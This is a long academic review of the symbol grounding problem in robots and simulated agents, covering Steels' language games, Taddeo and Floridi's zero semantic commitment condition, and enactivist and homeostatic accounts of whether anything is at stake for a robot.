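| Combining a basic and a combined action | 3 | from descriptions | 0.09 |

The robots came as close to the right posture after learning from words as after imitation. On the command PULL, for instance, a robot pressed both arms against an object and moved backwards, dragging it. The descriptions were the only new information the imitator received, so the movement must have come from the words it already knew.

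The robots did not follow the correct path as closely, and the difference was greatest for the actions learned last. This is probably because training pulls the response to GRAB first towards closing only the left arm and then towards closing only the right. The network may therefore settle on closing both arms with less force, which would take them to the same place more slowly.

Cangelosi and Riga acknowledge that they simplified a good deal. The imitator read the demonstrator's joint angles directly, without having to see them. The network also had a separate part for each group of joints, because earlier work had shown that robots needed this to combine actions. More important for language, the program that processed the descriptions removed the words "is" and "and". The robot received only a new name and two old ones, and always treated them as an instruction to do both things. It could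 not have distinguished "grab and then move" from "grab while moving", or learned from "don't grab".

In *Towards the Grounding of Abstract Words*, Stramandinoli, Cangelosi and Marocco used a simulated iCub to extend the approach to words for more general actions. The robot again learned basic movements first.

### From names to sentences

Cangelosi (2011), in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, responded to Steels' claim that the problem had been solved. He divided it into three subproblems: how an agent links symbols to things in the world, how it relates symbols to one another, and how a group of agents comes to share them. He agreed with Steels that researchers had made much progress on linking symbols to the world and on sharing them, citing the Talking Heads as an example. But he thought that the problem of relating symbols to one another had "not really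 been solved at all".

In Cangelosi's view, a word without relations to other words is only a label, like an animal's alarm call. These relations let people say new things and learn abstract words. He found that few robot models had any grammar, and that some of those that did relied on grammatical categories their designers had built in. He asked why, if the grounding problem was solved, nobody had built a robot that learned language as children do.

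Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology has since worked on part of this problem, how a learner comes to understand new combinations of familiar words. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues used a robot arm and coloured blocks. The work appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The commands had forms such as "grasp red", "move blue left" and "put green on blue", with five colours and eight actions making forty combinations. The researchers trained a neural network on some of these, together with camera pictures and joint angles from the real arm, and tested it on the rest.

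The network has separate parts for vision, joint angles and language, and another part that connects them. It represents each sentence as a point in a space of a few dimensions, and the same point influences the movement the network predicts. Given a command, the network searches for a sequence of movements and pictures that fits the command.

The network handled new combinations better when it had learned more varied ones. With the two largest sets, of forty and thirty combinations, training on 60% was enough for good results on the remaining combinations. Training on 40% was too little for any set. When the network failed, it usually chose the wrong colour or the wrong action, but its movement was otherwise sensible.

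Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also looked at where the sentences lay in the network's internal space. Commands for similar actions were close together, and the actions were arranged in much the same way for each colour. The network could therefore place a new sentence by extending the pattern. For example, the position of "move red left" relative to "grasp red" shows roughly where "move blue left" should lie relative to "grasp blue". With fewer combinations in training, the arrangement differed from colour to colour, and the network had no reliable pattern to extend.

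The variety of the commands may not be the whole explanation, because the larger sets also contained more sentences to learn from (32 in the largest and 7 in the smallest, when the highest share was used for training). The researchers also made the test easier by comparing the movements and pictures the network predicted with recordings, without having the arm carry out the new commands. The average error could be low even when the network had misinterpreted a command, since moving the wrong block looks a lot like moving the right one. The network was worse than the researchers had expected at producing the sentence that describes an observed movement.

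Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, removed the recorded examples and let simulated robots find out for themselves how to carry out commands. Each robot resembled a truck crane, with two driven wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. A command combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes, as in "push left blue dumbbell". The robots practised only 60 of the 180 possible commands.

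The robot received a reward for carrying out the command, and two further rewards for varied movement and for curiosity. Its curiosity differs from that of the robot dog. Before each observation, the robot's model has an estimate of the hidden state of the world, and afterwards it has a revised one. The change between the two, measured with a standard quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, appears in both of the functions that the robot minimises:

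F = change − accuracy

G = −change − reward − variety

The model learns by lowering F, which leads it to make estimates that need little revision. The part that controls movement learns by lowering G, where the revision term has the opposite sign, so it learns to prefer actions that force a large revision. The robot therefore seeks out what its model predicts poorly, and the model then learns to predict it. This rewards new information rather than progress. The arena contained nothing like the randomly moving toy, so the study did not test whether such a robot would keep attending to pure randomness.

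The robot also had a simple teacher. Whenever it achieved a possible goal, even the wrong one, a voice named what it had done. For example, if the robot was told to push the blue dumbbell but touched the top of a green pole, it heard the command for touching the green pole. In the most curious condition, the robot was curious about this voice as well as about what it saw and felt.

After 60,000 rounds of training, the most curious robots succeeded with 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, averaged over ten robots, while those without curiosity succeeded with 41%. But when Tinker and colleagues trained the robots without curiosity for twice as long, they reached 80.8%, so curiosity mainly made learning faster.

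The robots also learned in stages. They first carried out the commands they had practised and only later managed new ones, so they seem to have learned sentences by rote before they learned how the words combined. When some commands were exceptions to the general rule, performance rose, fell and rose again. Children show the same pattern with irregular verbs, which they often get right at first, then get wrong by applying the regular ending, and finally get right again. Other evidence for stages was weaker. Pushing an object to the left or right took longest to learn, but the remaining actions showed no clear difference in learning time, even though a robot has to get near an object before it can push it.

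Tinker and colleagues list several ways the robots differ from children. The robots heard full three-word commands from the start, with no earlier stage of hearing single words or learning without language, and had much less help than a parent gives. The sentences also lack the layered structure of real grammar.

These results are progress on the problem that Cangelosi thought needed most work. The robots learned from experience that a verb used with one object can apply to another, so their words are more than separate labels. However, every sentence is a command with a fixed pattern, and the robots cannot use one sentence to explain a word in another. Cangelosi and Riga's robots could learn a new word from old ones but did not use grammar. To follow "a zebra is a horse with stripes", a robot would need both that ability and the ability of the robots in Tani's group to use the pattern of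 a sentence.

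## Whether the designers supplied the meaning

People programmed all these robots, including the curious ones, so they may also have supplied whatever meaning the robots' symbols have. Van Hateren (2015) argues that an artificial system's designers and users ultimately decide what its symbols represent, and that connecting the symbols to sensors and motors provides only some grounding. He regards the symbol grounding problem as unsolved.

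Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved in 2008. He accepts that designers supplied the meanings in older robots, but argues that they did not in his own experiments.

### Steels' argument

Steels reasons as follows in his 2008 chapter:

1. A symbol is grounded if an agent has a method for deciding which things it applies to, such as a program that recognises red objects.
2. Shakey, the robot of the early 1970s, had such methods, but its designers had supplied them, and the meanings with them.
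3. The question is therefore whether a robot can set up the links between its symbols and the world by itself.
4. A robot that learns words from labelled examples finds its own methods, but the meanings still come from its teachers.
5. In the language games, agents make their own categories and invent their own words. Nobody programs these or teaches them.
6. If the agents had not managed to create and coordinate meanings, they would succeed in the games only as often as chance allows. In fact they succeed nearly always.
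7. The agents therefore generate their own meanings, and the symbol grounding problem is solved.

Success in the games, which Steels calls an objective test, shows that the agents have coordinated their words and categories, but not where the meanings came from. If a programmer had given every agent the same colour categories and dictionary, the agents would have done at least as well, and from the first game. The success rates support Steels' conclusion only if he is right that nobody supplied the categories and words.

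Steels's case against learning from examples also applies in part to his own robots. He praises a robot by Deb Roy and his colleagues that learned to use words from example sentences and situations, but he does not count this as a solution, partly because a person "sets up the world for the robot". Steels and his colleagues also choose the colour samples that their robots see. He points out that if they show only shades of blue, the robots will make very fine distinctions among blues. The remaining difference is that nobody tells his robots how to group the samples or what to call them.

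Steels calls a feature of a thing meaningful to someone if it matters in their dealings with it, whether for survival, keeping a job or getting on with other people. Colour is meaningful to a mushroom picker if it separates poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, but not if only shape does. An agent therefore needs a task that makes some distinctions matter and others not. For the colour agents, the designers chose the guessing game, in which red matters whenever it singles out the topic, and left the agents to discover which distinctions the game requires.

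In the same chapter, Steels also sets a higher standard than the colour game meets. He discusses a drawing of a double-decker bus by Monica, a four-year-old. The bus fills the page, the windows grow larger towards the front, where it is most fun to sit, and the conductor stands in the middle with a ticket machine. Steels concludes that solving the grounding problem requires understanding, at least in principle, how individuals choose meanings they find worth expressing, how perspective arises, and how meanings combine. His group has studied perspective with the robot dogs and combination in grammar experiments, but the colour game explains little about the choice of meanings. Its agents name red because red separates one sample from the others, whereas Monica drew the conductor large because buying a ticket was an event for her.

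### Symbols in programs and symbols with meaning

Steels thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing symbols in the programmer's sense, which he calls c-symbols, with signs that mean something to people, which he calls m-symbols. A neural network written in Lisp contains many c-symbols, but nobody would say this commits its programmer to a symbolic theory of the mind. He thinks many philosophers who reject traditional AI have misread c-symbols as m-symbols.

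Steels makes the same distinction for representations. A program that calculates how much water is left in a leaking tank has to represent the initial amount and the rate of flow. These are c-representations, which are only data that stand in for something during a calculation. Steels says a system may use them without being able to come up with the meanings they represent, or to interpret them. He and Searle therefore agree about the man in the Chinese room, who handles characters only by their shapes.

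According to Steels, nothing in the nature of an object makes it a representation. A broomstick is a toy horse because somebody decides that it is, others go along with this, and the broomstick plays that role in what they do next. A word stored in an agent's memory, such as "wabado", could likewise become an m-symbol through its role in the games. But Steels' account of human representations starts with a person deciding that one thing will stand for another. An agent with an unnamed category makes no obvious decision. Its program joins some random syllables and stores the result with the category. Steels would have to hold that this procedure can take the place of the person's decision, and his distinction does not establish that it can.

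Ziemke and Sharkey report a related argument about robots whose signs develop through adaptation to their surroundings. People often cannot interpret these signs, and human design alone cannot explain how they arose, so some researchers hold that the robots could, at least in theory, have "first hand semantics". Nobody can have assigned a meaning to a sign that nobody can read, but such a sign may also mean nothing to the robot.

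### The zero semantic commitment condition

In 2005, three years before Steels' chapter appeared, two philosophers had proposed a strict test for any claim of this kind. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, call it the zero semantic commitment condition. It has three clauses:

- (a) Nobody may presuppose meaning that is already installed in the agent.
- (b) Nobody who already commands meanings may supply them to the agent from outside.
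- (c) The agent may have capacities and resources of its own, such as algorithms, sensors, motors and ways of learning, as long as these are not themselves semantic.

Steels would accept the first two clauses, since he rejects Shakey and learning from examples on the same grounds. It is hard to tell a semantic resource from a mere capacity. Taddeo and Floridi do not define the difference, but they reviewed eight proposals and judged that all of them failed, and those judgments show where they draw the line.

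Taddeo and Floridi argue that if a teacher trains Harnad's neural network with correct answers, the teacher supplies the meaning. They also reject a network that looks for patterns without a teacher, because somebody chose its built-in biases and feature detectors, and a person has to check whether its groupings make sense. They reject Kismet, an expressive robot head built at MIT, for a more obvious reason. A trainer showed it a green object while saying "green", then hid the object until Kismet asked for it with a similar sound. The trainer had connected the word to the object, and Taddeo and Floridi think this differs little from loading a table of words into the robot.

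Taddeo and Floridi judge two other systems more harshly. CLARION, designed by Ron Sun, tries out actions and learns from rewards which ones lead to its goal. Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmer chose its tasks, goals and rewards. Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen had a robot record its distance from an object at regular intervals. The robot grouped similar distance curves together without anyone labelling them, so that chasing something and escaping from it fell into different groups. It then used the groups to predict what would happen next. Taddeo and Floridi still fail this robot, because plotting the readings as distance against time is already an interpretation, which the programmers supplied.

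If a pair of axes counts as a semantic resource, it is hard to see what clause (c) still allows, because every sensor delivers its readings in some form, and in a robot somebody has chosen that form. A more useful test counts a built-in element as meaning supplied by the designers only if it settles in advance what a particular sign stands for. An element that merely makes certain signs possible or likely counts as a capacity. This test is more lenient than the one Taddeo and Floridi apply in practice, but it still excludes Shakey and Kismet.

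### What the designers built in

In the discussion after his talk, Steels said that his agents started from scratch because he wanted to emphasise "that we didn't put anything in". When Roy asked what was innate, he named the basic mechanisms, such as a memory that links items in both directions and an ability to deal with sequences. The designers of the colour study built in rather more than that:

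| Built in | What this settled | What it left to the agents | Capacity or meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour space | which colours are similar, roughly as people see them | where one category ends and the next begins | capacity |
| Form of the categories | that a category surrounds one or more central points | how many categories to make, and where | capacity |
| 95% threshold | how often an agent must succeed before it stops adding categories freely | which categories it makes | capacity, with a standard set by the designers |
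| Syllables | the sounds available for words | which word goes with which category | capacity |
| Game script | that a word serves to pick out an object for a partner | what each word picks out | partly meaning |
| Pointing | that the gesture indicates the topic | nothing | meaning |
| Scoring rule | which outcomes strengthen or weaken a link | which links survive | capacity, but with a goal set by the designers |

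The syllables are the easiest case because they mean nothing until an agent links a word to a category. The designers could have used numbers instead without changing anything important.

The colour space is more debatable, because people's judgements of colour influenced its design. It gives the agents a human sense of which colours are alike. It is also their only source of information, so they can form only colour categories and could never discover that size or shape was more useful. Taddeo and Floridi would probably call it a built-in feature detector. But if the space contained the meanings, all the populations that used it would have ended up with the same categories, and they did not. The space seems to do for the agents roughly what eyes do for people, who don't choose how their eyes respond to light either.

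The 95% threshold influences how finely an agent divides the colours. With a lower threshold, the agent would stop adding categories sooner and probably end up with fewer. The threshold sets how much failure is acceptable, and the agent has no part in choosing it, although no particular colour depends on it.

The game script and the pointing gesture contain more meaning than the other elements. The agents invent the names, but a hearer that meets an unknown word already treats it as the name of a category that singles out the topic. It does not have to discover that sounds can be names, or that the other agent is trying to direct its attention.

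Pointing is a stronger case of supplied meaning, because the agents did not work out for themselves what the gesture means. When the speaker points to an object after a failure, the hearer takes that object to be what the speaker was talking about. In the colour simulation, which has no arms or cameras, the program in effect tells the hearer which chip was the topic. The gesture conveys only which object was meant, but every word the agents share depends on it.

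Steels claims that the agents' symbols and their meanings did not come from human design, and this is true of each particular word and category. But the designers did supply a purpose for words, a goal, and one sign with a fixed meaning, the pointing gesture. A designer could in principle have agents learn to point before they learn to name things, so how much the designers' contribution matters depends mostly on the goal.

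### Vogt's robots and the guessing game

Taddeo and Floridi did not assess Steels' argument, which he had not yet published in this form. The closest proposal they examined was by Paul Vogt, who earned his doctorate in Steels' laboratory and was the first to have robots play language games. In Vogt's *The physical symbol grounding problem* (2002), the robots develop their symbols "from scratch" in games about a few objects.

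Vogt takes his definition of a symbol from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A symbol has a form (such as a word), a referent (the object in the world) and a meaning, which for Vogt is the category that connects the two in use. Every symbol is therefore grounded by definition. The remaining problem is technical, and Vogt calls it the physical symbol grounding problem. It concerns how a robot can construct the connection between form, meaning and referent when the same object looks different each time.

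*How mobile robots can self-organise a vocabulary* (Vogt, 2015), the published version of Vogt's thesis, describes experiments with two Lego robots and four light sources. Under the best settings, the robots communicated successfully in about 75% of games after 10,000 games. They used sixteen words, six of them frequently. In one series of games they proposed more than 2,500 distinguishing categories for the four lights, because a light produces different readings when seen from another place. Only about 500 were ever used successfully in communication. Using one word for many categories allowed the robots to treat a light as the same thing from one occasion to the next.

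Of Taddeo and Floridi's two objections, the one they consider more important concerns the definition of a symbol. They say that for Peirce a sign has meaning only for an interpreter, and that one has to show that a robot is an interpreter rather than assume it. They quote Vogt's admission that he assumes robots that construct such symbols do so meaningfully. The objection is sound, because defining all symbols as meaningful doesn't show that a robot has symbols.

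They also object that the guessing game cannot ground symbols, because the players must already have grounded symbols and only come to share them by playing. They compare the players to several people with Harnad's Chinese dictionary, who would do no better together than one person would alone.

This does not fit the game even as Taddeo and Floridi describe it, because their robots first form categories in a discrimination game and then name them. Vogt's robots had no categories at the start. Vogt also argues against grounding symbols first and agreeing on words afterwards, because languages divide up the world differently. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, describe where things are as uphill, downhill or across, and a newcomer can learn this division only from the way they talk.

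The objection fits the colour study even less well. Steels and Belpaeme's agents also began with no categories and no words, and the words they heard helped to shape their categories from the start. The comparison with the dictionary fails too, because the agents see the colours as well as hearing the words, and the speaker shows them which colour it was naming.

The guessing game itself doesn't presuppose grounded symbols. One can revise the objection to say that the agents' categories only sort colours and nothing in the game turns them into meanings, but this is the objection about interpreters again, and it would apply equally to a lone agent.

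Taddeo and Floridi overlook a weakness in Vogt's own robots. The designers had nearly sorted the lights into four kinds before the robots formed any categories. For each light a robot detects, its program divides the reading on every channel by the strongest reading. Invented readings of 200, 40, 10 and 5, for example, would become 1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.025. An observer can tell which of the four lights it is from the channel with the value 1. The colour agents had no such help, because their colour space does not divide the chips into groups.

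### Meanings from actions

In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, published two years after their review, Taddeo and Floridi (2007) proposed a solution that they believe meets their own condition. In their action-based semantics, the first meaning of a symbol is the internal state that an action puts the agent into. The meaning doesn't depend on the action's goal, so even a random or mistaken movement can provide one.

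Their example is FOTOC, a robot with light sensors that moves around a laboratory. It consists of two machines. One of them senses and moves, while the other has no contact with the world and only reads the states of the first. When FOTOC turns left, this happens:

1. The movement puts the first machine into a state, S. Because the state depends on the robot's interaction with its environment, e, Taddeo and Floridi write S = f(e).
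2. The second machine reads this state, but in less detail.
3. It looks in its memory for a state it cannot tell apart from this one. If it finds none, it takes an unused symbol from its stock and stores the two together. The symbol is then g(S), or g(f(e)).
4. If FOTOC later turns left by a different angle, and its machinery does not register the difference, it produces the same symbol again.

The symbol therefore names a group of similar movements. If the second machine registers the states in very little detail, it may have one symbol for turning in either direction. Each machine's construction determines how much detail it registers. Taddeo and Floridi compare this to a plant that turns in response to blue light but not red. They argue that such selectivity involves no meaning, so their condition permits it.

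The second machine also has to learn to use its symbols consistently. Taddeo and Floridi suggest combining simulated evolution with psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that connections grow stronger the more often they are used. Agents in different parts of an environment receive extra energy for useful features, and in some places the environment rewards those that follow Hebb's rule.

The agents communicate only after this, through the guessing game. In Taddeo and Floridi's scenario, three kinds of predator attack the agents. Some agents have one symbol for all three kinds, and others have a symbol for each. An agent that hears a symbol and hides when it should is more likely to survive, so the useful symbols spread. Taddeo and Floridi put the game last because they think meaning that arose from the game, as in Wittgenstein's account, would depend on goals and agreements, which their condition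 rules out.

Meaning is therefore supposed to begin in a shared task for Steels' agents, and in a single agent's movements for Taddeo and Floridi's FOTOC. Taddeo and Floridi present a design and a scenario for its evolution but report no trial of it, whereas Steels' agents have played the games.

Taddeo and Floridi's design probably does not meet their own condition. In 2005 they rejected Sun's suggestion that his system could evolve the directedness it needed, because a programmer would choose the environment and the fitness formula. In 2007 they replied that their own scenario has no overall formula, since each agent adapts to the place it inhabits. But in a simulation somebody also has to decide which features earn energy in which place, and Taddeo and Floridi merely suppose that some places reward Hebb's rule.

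They also say that similar agents will attach similar symbols to similar states, so part of the agreement between agents comes from how they are built, whereas Steels' agents have to reach agreement by playing games. If FOTOC's built-in level of detail is only a capacity, the colour agents' colour space and the form of their categories must be capacities too. By the same standard, the colour agents do no worse than FOTOC, except perhaps in that their designers gave them a goal directly instead of letting evolution provide one.

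A later critic has also argued that the solution breaks its authors' own condition, that it ties symbols to internal states too loosely, and that the theory's idea of an action is defective. The critic adds that the symbols cannot misrepresent anything, so they are useless to the agent and it has no clear reason to have them. The complaint about uselessness is strong, because FOTOC's second machine attaches a symbol to every state it is sent, but in the basic design nothing the robot does depends on the result. A colour agent at least uses its words to get a partner to pick the right object.

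### Whether an agent may have goals

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no system could meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition, because meaning requires goals. A symbol has meaning only if it can be used rightly or wrongly, and an agent's actions can be right or wrong only if it is trying to do something. According to Müller, if an agent has goals, they came from its construction or from outside, and the condition excludes both. If it has no goals, it is like a sunflower that turns towards the light, and its states mean nothing to it. FOTOC therefore either has goals, which violates the condition, or merely interacts with its surroundings.

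Animals would also fail a condition that excludes everything inborn. Müller imagines an animal that looks for food and shelter and develops signs for the things it cares about. He thinks this could not happen within one generation, so a realistic account has to describe how a species developed meaning, and each animal is born with what its species evolved. The condition would therefore seem to exclude the only known cases of meaning.

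Müller's own view provides a way out of the dilemma. He says that plants and protozoa have goals but no meanings. If so, a goal is not in itself a semantic resource, and clause (c) would allow an agent to have one. Taddeo and Floridi are committed to much the same view, since they say that goal-directed behaviour can evolve without semantic resources, as in sunflowers. They disagree with Müller only about whether the sunflower has a goal that matters.

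Taddeo and Floridi judged that CLARION failed their condition because its programmer had set its goals and rewards. If goals are permissible, that is no longer a sufficient reason, and the scoring rule of the colour agents is not a sufficient reason to fail them either. Someone who accepted evolved goals but rejected programmed ones, because a programmer has something in mind and evolution does not, would be applying a rule about where goals come from, whereas Taddeo and Floridi's condition is about meaning.

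Allowing goals seems more reasonable, since the strict reading excludes animals. On the more lenient reading, Steels' agents violate the condition only through the meaning they receive in the pointing gesture and the game script. This is a much smaller violation than Shakey's, but it contradicts Steels' claim that human design is completely absent.

Müller gives Steels part of what he wants. He accepts that the experimenters put in abilities and not meanings, but then objects that they also chose the settings that make the games succeed, and that they decided what success is. To say that the robots model some of the functions of communication is therefore not to say that they understand, just as "a model of lactation does not produce milk". (For whom the success counts is a further question, which concerns the stakes for the robot more than the origin of its symbols.)

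### What Steels claimed later

Müller proposes separating an easy grounding problem from a hard one, as the philosopher David Chalmers did for consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables an agent to do, and Müller lists Steels' robots among the existing answers. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, including the experience of understanding something. Müller thinks that research with robots has not addressed the hard problem, and that it may be badly posed.

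Steels explained that his 2008 claim concerned the easy problem. By "solved", he meant that we know enough to set up experiments in which groups of agents organise their own grounded symbols. He called this an effective solution "if there is ever going to be one". He expected further experiments on tense, the roles that objects play in events, and the classification of actions. He left it to psychologists to find out whether people coordinate their symbols as his agents do, and said that he had given no evidence that they do.

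By 2012 he was describing the problem more cautiously. In the abstract of *Tackling the symbol grounding problem*, a talk at an Italian research institute, Steels (2012) said that some aspects of the problem had been solved and others had not. He presented language games as a way to study it and promised to discuss experiments on the outstanding issues, but did not list them. These experiments probably include the ones he had called for in 2008. His 2012 wording fits the evidence better than the earlier chapter's title, because agents in the games make their own categories and words, but only within a practice of naming that their designers set up.

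## Whether anything is at stake for the robot

Steels himself holds that a feature of the world is meaningful only if it matters to someone. Agents could make all their own categories and words and still not meet this standard, because the categories might not matter to them.

Steels and Belpaeme also use mushrooms as their example. People who eat them need to see fine shades of orange only if these separate the edible kinds from the inedible. Steels and Belpaeme use "ecology" for the things in the environment that are functionally significant to the agent. But their simulations show the agents colour chips instead of mushrooms. The program picks the chips at random, and any chip can be the topic. They acknowledge that this leaves no strong distinction between what is present and what is significant.

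An agent that fails in a guessing game lowers a score, perhaps changes a category, and plays the next game under the same conditions. In the version with genetic evolution, half the agents disappear in each generation, but they can't do anything to avoid it because they don't learn during their lives. Putting the agents into humanoid robots doesn't put more at stake either. Since they take turns in the same bodies, an agent whose robot broke could continue in a different one.

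### Success for whom

In the discussion after Steels's talk, Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what it "buys" the agents to use words in the same way. Steels replied that communication would otherwise fail, and that agents are more likely to succeed the more their usage agrees. This explains why agents with similar vocabularies succeed in more games, but not what an agent gains by succeeding. A diner who asks for the salt and is understood gets the salt, whereas the colour agents' game ends when one names a chip and its partner points to it.

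Müller raises the same difficulty about communicative success when he asks "'success' to whom?" The question bears on his argument that only an agent with goals can use a symbol wrongly. But rules alone also provide a kind of right and wrong. Müller notes that even a purely formal system has well-formed formulas and rules of derivation, whether or not its symbols stand for anything. When a hearer among the colour agents points to the wrong chip, it has failed by the rules of the game, but it is less clear that it has failed at anything it was trying to do.

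Steels's wording doesn't reflect this difference. He requires distinctions that are "relevant to the agent", and concludes that the agent must be able to introduce new ones "based on the needs of the task". For a mushroom picker, the needs of the task are the picker's own needs. The colour game also has requirements, but meeting them gives the agents nothing they need.

### Systems that have to keep themselves going

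The enactive approach to the mind, which goes back to a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, offers a theory of what is missing. It now treats minds as growing out of the way living things maintain themselves. Froese and Ziemke (2009) apply it to robots in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. They accept that an agent needs sensors and motors that connect it to the world in a continuous loop, but deny that this is enough for anything to matter to it.

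Froese and Ziemke also deny that designers can solve the problem by adding motives. One of their examples is Domenico Parisi's robot, which has two extra inputs, for hunger and thirst. These inputs influence what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think that saying it wants a drink is at best a metaphor. The extra signals only complicate the calculation between the robot's sensors and its motors, and an observer supplies the label "thirst". They would presumably object in the same way to a curious robot's reward for learning progress and to Steels' autotelic principle.

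Froese and Ziemke find the missing element in the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas considered a target-seeking torpedo, which seems to pursue a goal because it senses and steers. Such a machine, like a robot, still exists when it is switched off, whereas an organism must constantly rebuild itself from the matter it takes in to stay alive. Jonas thought that this gives the organism a concern, at the very least to continue existing.

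The theory combines self-production with precariousness. A living cell produces itself, whereas a watch is assembled from finished parts. The cell's chemical reactions make its membrane, which holds the ingredients together so the reactions can continue. The cell is precarious because it would fall apart if this activity stopped. Varela used "autonomy" for the general pattern, in which processes depend on one another and together set themselves apart from their surroundings. He applied it to immune systems, nervous systems and social systems. Unlike Searle, enactivists therefore do not require a particular chemistry.

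Self-production alone gives a crude standard, since everything that does not destroy the system is equally acceptable. Froese and Ziemke therefore add the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo's condition of adaptivity, which requires the system to detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act to move away from them. A bacterium that swims away from a poison before the dose is fatal would be an example. Conditions can get better or worse for such a system while it is still alive.

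Applied to the robots, the argument is as follows:

1. A sign means something to a system only if it bears on how things go for that system.
2. Things can go well or badly for a system only if it keeps itself in existence by its own activity and could fail to.
3. Present robots do not keep themselves in existence in this way.
4. Nothing can therefore go well or badly for present robots, and their signs mean nothing to them.

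Steels himself ties meaning to importance, and nobody claims that his robots produce themselves. The argument that nothing is at stake for them therefore depends on the claim that only a self-maintaining system has anything to gain or lose.

Froese and Ziemke support this claim with an example from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who would count a robot as cognitive if it used its sensors to keep moving on a table without falling off. Froese and Ziemke imagine adding a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. It would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, but this would matter only to the experimenter. The same objection applies to the guessing game. If Steels and Belpaeme had counted a game as a success whenever the hearer avoided the topic, the agents would have adjusted their scores by the new rule and been no worse off, but a poison harms a bacterium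 whatever anyone counts as success.

### Whether self-maintenance is what counts

Froese and Ziemke admit that their conclusion does not follow by logical necessity, and suggest judging it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. They cannot prove that a system has a concern just because it keeps itself going. A biologist can describe how a cell repairs its membrane without adding that the repair is good for the cell.

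*Living systems*, a critique of the enactive approach, makes a similar point by comparing the approach with autopoiesis, or self-production, an older theory that Varela developed with Humberto Maturana in the 1970s. Both schools observe that organisms and their environments continually shape each other, but they draw different conclusions. The critique argues that this observation does not justify the enactivists' talk of purposes.

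Enactivists such as Froese and Ziemke also appeal to our own experience, following the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. We know that we have a point of view on the world, and we see other animals as having one too. This is a good reason to think that living things can have something at stake, but it doesn't show that only living things can.

The theory also has to explain why people care about so many things that don't affect their survival. Monica, the four-year-old in Steels's example, cared about the front seats of a bus, though her survival didn't depend on them. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, raises the possibility that habits are self-sustaining identities in addition to that of the organism. A habit lasts only while someone practises it, and practice makes it stronger. Something could then be at stake in a habit even if it doesn't help the organism survive.

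The colour agents have something faintly similar, since their categories and words also last only if the agents use them. But only the word or category is at risk, and the agent does just as well with another. The program also does all the adding and subtracting, and would keep running if every category vanished.

A programmer could easily put the agents themselves at risk. Each agent could have a store of energy that shrinks with every failed game, and the computer could delete the agent when the store runs out. The agent would then have to communicate to keep existing. Few people would think this extra code gave its words meaning, and Froese and Ziemke would probably compare the energy store to Parisi's hunger signal. Since it is so easy to make a program precarious, the enactive argument has to rely mainly on self-production.

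It is unclear why self-production should matter so much. A dialysis machine does the work of a patient's kidneys, but the patient's words mean as much as anyone else's. An enactivist can answer that the patient's cells still produce themselves. That reply makes the theory consistent with the example, but the words seem to matter to the patient because of what the patient stands to lose, not because of how the patient's cells are made.

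### Foragers that sort mushrooms

Some simulated agents do gain or lose by their categories. Cangelosi and Harnad (2002), in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, put foragers into a world of 400 cells with forty mushrooms. The foragers had to learn what to do with each kind:

| Mushroom | Correct action |
|---|---|
| Black spots on top | eat it |
| Dark stalk | mark the place |
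| Both | eat it, mark the place and come back later |
| Neither | none of these |

The mushrooms also had three features that the foragers had to learn to ignore. Each forager had a small neural network that received the direction and features of the nearest mushroom and sometimes another forager's call. The network's outputs were a movement, an action and a call. The population went through simulated evolution, in which foragers had to sort the mushrooms well to leave offspring.

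Cangelosi and Harnad compared two ways for foragers to learn a category. In "toil", a forager learned by trial and error with correction. In "theft", it learned a new category from other foragers' calls, which described the category by combining ones it already had. Theft always outperformed toil, and Cangelosi and Harnad believe that language gave our ancestors the same advantage. These foragers therefore gain something from words, which is the kind of answer Pulvermüller was asking for.

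However, the stakes are smaller than they sound. Every forager lives for 2,000 actions, so one that sorts badly has fewer descendants but not a shorter life. Cangelosi and Harnad offer an interpretation of the marking in which mushrooms with dark stalks give off a painful toxin and digging in the earth blocks its effects. But after each action, the program compares the forager's output with the correct one and adjusts the network, so the forager does not learn from pain.

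This correction also means that the designers decided in advance which categories the foragers should learn. Steels' agents make their own categories but, unlike the foragers, have nothing to lose when they fail.

### Robots that regulate themselves

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose robots that would have something to lose. They observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but do not ask "whose goals?" They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, regulating their bodies to stay in a state compatible with life. Damasio, a neuroscientist, holds that feelings are the mental expression of that state. He and Man write, in a passage quoted by Science News in *A will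 to survive might take AI to the next level*, that today's robots lack feelings because their designers have not enabled them to represent their internal state in a way they could experience.

Man and Damasio suggest using soft robotics, which means building machines from flexible materials. Engineers have already made electronic skin that detects damage and circuits that repair themselves. Man and Damasio expect machines built on these principles to have an equivalent of feeling and to work better in a range of environments, and they hope the machines will help researchers study consciousness. But nobody had yet built such a machine, and they say only that it might acquire a source of motivation under certain conditions.

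Evolution gave animals their drive to survive, and few people think this makes the drive any less their own, so a robot's goal might be its own even though designers chose it. It matters more whether the robot's existence depends on what it does. A robot can have a program for avoiding danger without being in any, and a fragile robot can be unaware that it is about to break. Man and Damasio's proposal is better than a hunger signal alone because it combines a vulnerable body with an ability to sense and regulate its own condition, which is close to what Di Paolo means by adaptivity. The robot still would not produce itself, so Froese and Ziemke would not accept it as a complete solution.

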